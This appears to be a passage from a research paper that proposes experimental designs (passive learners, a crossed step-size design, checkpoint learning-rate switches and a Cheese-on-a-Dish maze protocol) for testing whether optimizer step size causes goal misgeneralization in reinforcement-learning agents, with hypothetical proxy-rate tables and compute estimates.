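PPO would be the natural choice for a passive learner, since most of the documented cases used it. But its ratio $r_t$ divides the learner's probability of an action by the probability under an "old" policy, and Hilton and colleagues point out that this old policy serves two purposes. It corrects for how often each action appears in the data, which requires the policy that gathered the data, and it limits how fast the learner changes, which requires a recent version of the learner. In ordinary PPO these are the same policy, but they differ when another agent gathered the data.

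Suppose the agent that gathered the data moved left with probability 0.05 in a situation where the learner would do so with probability 0.5. If the gathering agent serves as the old policy, the ratio is 10, far outside the clip range. The clip then removes the gradient from examples where moving left turned out well, but examples where it turned out badly still count, with ten times the weight. For actions that the learner takes much less often than the gathering agent did, only good results have an effect. In both cases the clip favours updates that bring the learner closer to the gathering agent, so learners at every step size would tend to inherit its goal, and the experiment would exaggerate the data-mediated effect.

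Using the learner's own recent policy in both roles doesn't work either. When Hilton and colleagues did this while training PPO on its own slightly outdated data in 16 Procgen games, training was highly unstable. Using a different policy for each role worked much better, and performance held up until the data were about eight rounds old, or just over 500,000 game steps. But that is about 0.25% of a CoinRun run, and the data came from an earlier version of the same agent rather than a different agent. The advantages would still be a problem, since they partly reflect what the data-gathering agent did next. An experiment that lasts for all of training therefore needs a method designed to learn from other policies' data, such as DQN, despite the weaknesses that tandem learning exposed.

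### Crossing the learner's step size with the data

A crossed design trains passive learners at two step sizes on data from active agents trained at the same two step sizes, which gives four combinations. The table shows hypothetical proxy rates for this design. The proxy rate is the share of competent learners that pursue the proxy goal.

| | Data from low-rate agents | Data from high-rate agents |
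|---|---|---|
| Low-rate learner | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| High-rate learner | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Raising both rates lowers the proxy rate from 0.90 to 0.60, a total change of −0.30. Raising only the learner's rate changes it by −0.05 on either kind of data, which is the direct effect. Changing only the source of the data changes it by −0.25 for either learner, which is the data-mediated effect. The two add up to the total:

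$$-0.05 + (-0.25) = -0.30.$$

In this example, larger steps reduce goal misgeneralization mostly by changing the agent's experience. Someone who saw only the two ordinary cases, 0.90 and 0.60, might well have attributed the whole reduction to the optimizer's bias.

Now suppose that low-rate learners on high-rate data have a proxy rate of 0.85 instead of 0.65. The total is still −0.30, but the split depends on the order of the changes. Changing the learner first and then the data gives −0.05 for the learner and −0.25 for the data. Changing the data first gives −0.05 for the data and −0.25 for the learner. On Pearl's definitions, which start from the low-rate case each time, both effects are −0.05, and the remaining −0.20 appears only when both change:

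$$0.60 - 0.85 - 0.85 + 0.90 = -0.20.$$

This is an *interaction*, which could arise if high-rate agents happened to see the coin from more angles and only a high-rate learner could use those views. Dividing the −0.20 equally between the learner and the data would be a convention rather than a finding, so it is better to report all four numbers.

The learners in all four groups have to be passive. If the 0.90 came from active agents and the 0.65 from passive ones, part of the difference would come from passive learning itself. The experiment also needs streams from many active agents. Training a hundred learners on one agent's stream measures how much learners vary, but that stream may be unusual for its step size. A better design trains one low-rate and one high-rate learner on each stream, both from the same starting weights. Small direct effects would still take many learners to detect,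 since distinguishing 0.90 from 0.85 with the usual error rates would require about 680 unpaired learners in each group.

### Whether fixed data still count as reinforcement learning

One might object that an agent's influence on its own data is what makes the problem reinforcement learning, so an experiment that removes this influence studies a different problem. Ostrovski and colleagues lend this objection some support by conjecturing that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, and that an agent's own experience stabilizes it. Iordan and colleagues found that the edge of stability appeared on fixed data but not reliably on an agent's own, which also suggests that step size may behave differently in the two settings.

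The objection limits what a direct effect can tell us, but the effect is still real. If two competent learners see the same data in the same order and adopt different goals because of their step sizes, the optimizer has affected which goal is learned, as the claim about implicit bias says. But the same difference might not appear in ordinary training, where each learner would soon start correcting its own mistakes.

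An experimenter could also move from passive learning toward ordinary training in steps, by letting learners generate 0, 10, 20 and 50 percent of their data. A difference in goals that persists as the share rises is more likely to matter in ordinary training, while one that disappears at 10 percent was probably specific to passive learning.

### Switching the learning rate at a checkpoint

PPO can keep using its own data if the experiment starts from a saved agent. The experimenter copies the agent's weights and the optimizer's running averages, then continues training one copy at the old learning rate and another at a new rate. The copies share a history, and if their random choices are also the same, they collect the same first batch. After that, each copy gathers its own data, so the experiment estimates the total effect of the later step size on an agent with that history. Brown and Young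 used a similar branching design when they trained copies of an agent on different second goals.

The result depends on when the learning rate is switched. A late switch may have no effect because the agent's goal is already set, and an early one is almost the same as an ordinary sweep. Branching at several points in training would show when the learning rate stops mattering. Switching from low to high in some runs and from high to low in others would also help. If the goal follows the early rate in both cases, the first part of training determined the goal. That would still leave open whether the optimizer or the early data were responsible, because a checkpoint reflects both.

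Suddenly changing the learning rate can also disturb training for reasons unrelated to goals. The size of the agent's weights depends on the old rate, so the new rate may have a larger or smaller effect than it would have had from the start of training. Researchers can measure how far goals drift without a switch by continuing to train some copies at the old rate with new random seeds.

### Holding the effective learning rate constant

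Normalize-and-Project, which undoes the growth of the weights, would keep the effective step sizes of agents trained at learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.0001 a factor of five apart throughout training. If the two rates lead to different goals only in agents trained without it, weight growth probably contributes to the difference.

The method's extra normalization layers alone may change the agent's goals, so the ordinary agents need the same layers. A constant effective rate can also prevent an agent from mastering a game, as it did for some Rainbow agents on Atari. To avoid that, the experimenter could measure how the effective rate falls in an ordinary agent with a high set rate and impose the same decline on an agent with a low set rate. If the second agent learns the first one's goal, the effective rate matters more than the set rate. Both agents still collect their own data, so this design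 can't isolate the direct effect unless the experimenter combines it with passive learning.

### A protocol for a small maze

The maze must allow agents trained with different step sizes to behave differently. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simplified Cheese in the Corner with the mouse and the cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. There are only 14,520 ways to place them, so one could test an agent on every placement. But when α is zero, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and agents may well learn to run there at every step size.

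Cheese on a Dish is more suitable because both objects move around the maze and because the number of dish grids in the input controls how strongly agents favour the dish. A pilot study could find a number of grids, perhaps two or three, at which some agents prefer the cheese and others the dish when α is zero.

A version with one dish grid provides a check on the whole experiment. At α = 0, the cheese grid and the dish grid are identical throughout training, and their starting weights come from the same distribution. Swapping the two grids' starting weights turns any agent into an equally likely agent with the opposite preference. If the test levels are symmetric between the two objects, the average preference must be 50 percent at every learning rate, so any other result would indicate a mistake.

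The protocol would have four parts:

1. **Fixed data.** Label the best move in a large set of maze positions, using a graph algorithm like the one with which Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best possible return. Train networks to predict these moves at learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and stop each at the same training loss. Use α = 0 and α = 1 percent.
2. **PPO sweep.** Train 150 agents at each of the four rates with α at 0, 0.1 and 1 percent. Add 20 per rate at 10 percent, to confirm that every rate can produce cheese-seekers, and 150 at the lowest and highest rates for the one-grid check.
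3. **Crossed design.** At α = 0, train 150 active DQN agents at a low rate and 150 at a high one, each with two passive learners, one per rate. The active agents should take some random actions. At every position they visit, the simulator should also try the moves they didn't choose and add the results to the data, which fills part of the gap that makes passive learners fail.
4. **Checkpoint switches.** Take the α = 0 agents from the sweep at the lowest and highest rates, and switch copies to the other rate after 10 and 50 percent of training.

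At 40 minutes a run, the PPO sweep would take about 1,450 GPU-hours and the switches about 280. If DQN networks take about as long to train, the 900 in the crossed design would add 600 GPU-hours. The total is well below the 3,900 GPU-hours that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for their published experiments.

Every agent would play the same 256 distinguishing levels, and the experimenter would record whether it reached the cheese first, the dish first or neither. The experimenter could measure accidental contact as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, by making the second object invisible. Return on ordinary levels would measure competence. Some randomly generated levels have no solution, so results on distinguishing levels should be compared with those of agents trained only on such levels, not with a perfect score. Saving agents throughout training would allow comparisons at equal experience and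 at equal skill.

The table lists the results that would count for or against each premise of the claim about implicit bias. "No difference" means the 95 percent confidence interval excludes a gap of 15 percentage points in either direction. With 150 agents per learning rate, the interval extends about 11 points each way, so the observed gap would have to be under about 4 points.

| Premise | Result in favour | Result against |
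|---|---|---|
| Step size changes which solution the optimizer finds on the same data | At α = 0 and equal training loss, networks at different rates differ in how often they prefer the dish | No difference between rates |
| This still holds for goals in reinforcement learning | Competent passive learners at the two rates differ in their goals on the same streams | No difference, although the networks trained on fixed data did differ |
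| The change comes from the optimizer's bias and not from the data | The learner's rate accounts for most of the total change on both kinds of data | The source of the data accounts for nearly all of it |
| The change exceeds seed variation among comparable agents | PPO agents differ by more than chance at equal skill, and the result survives counting the incompetent ones | No difference at any α |

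Varying α also tests whether larger steps amplify exceptions, as Barsbey and colleagues found in image classifiers. That mechanism would favour the cheese when α is 0.1 or 1 percent but have no effect when α is zero. The crossed design is worth running even if the PPO sweep finds no difference at zero, because direct and data-mediated effects could have cancelled out.
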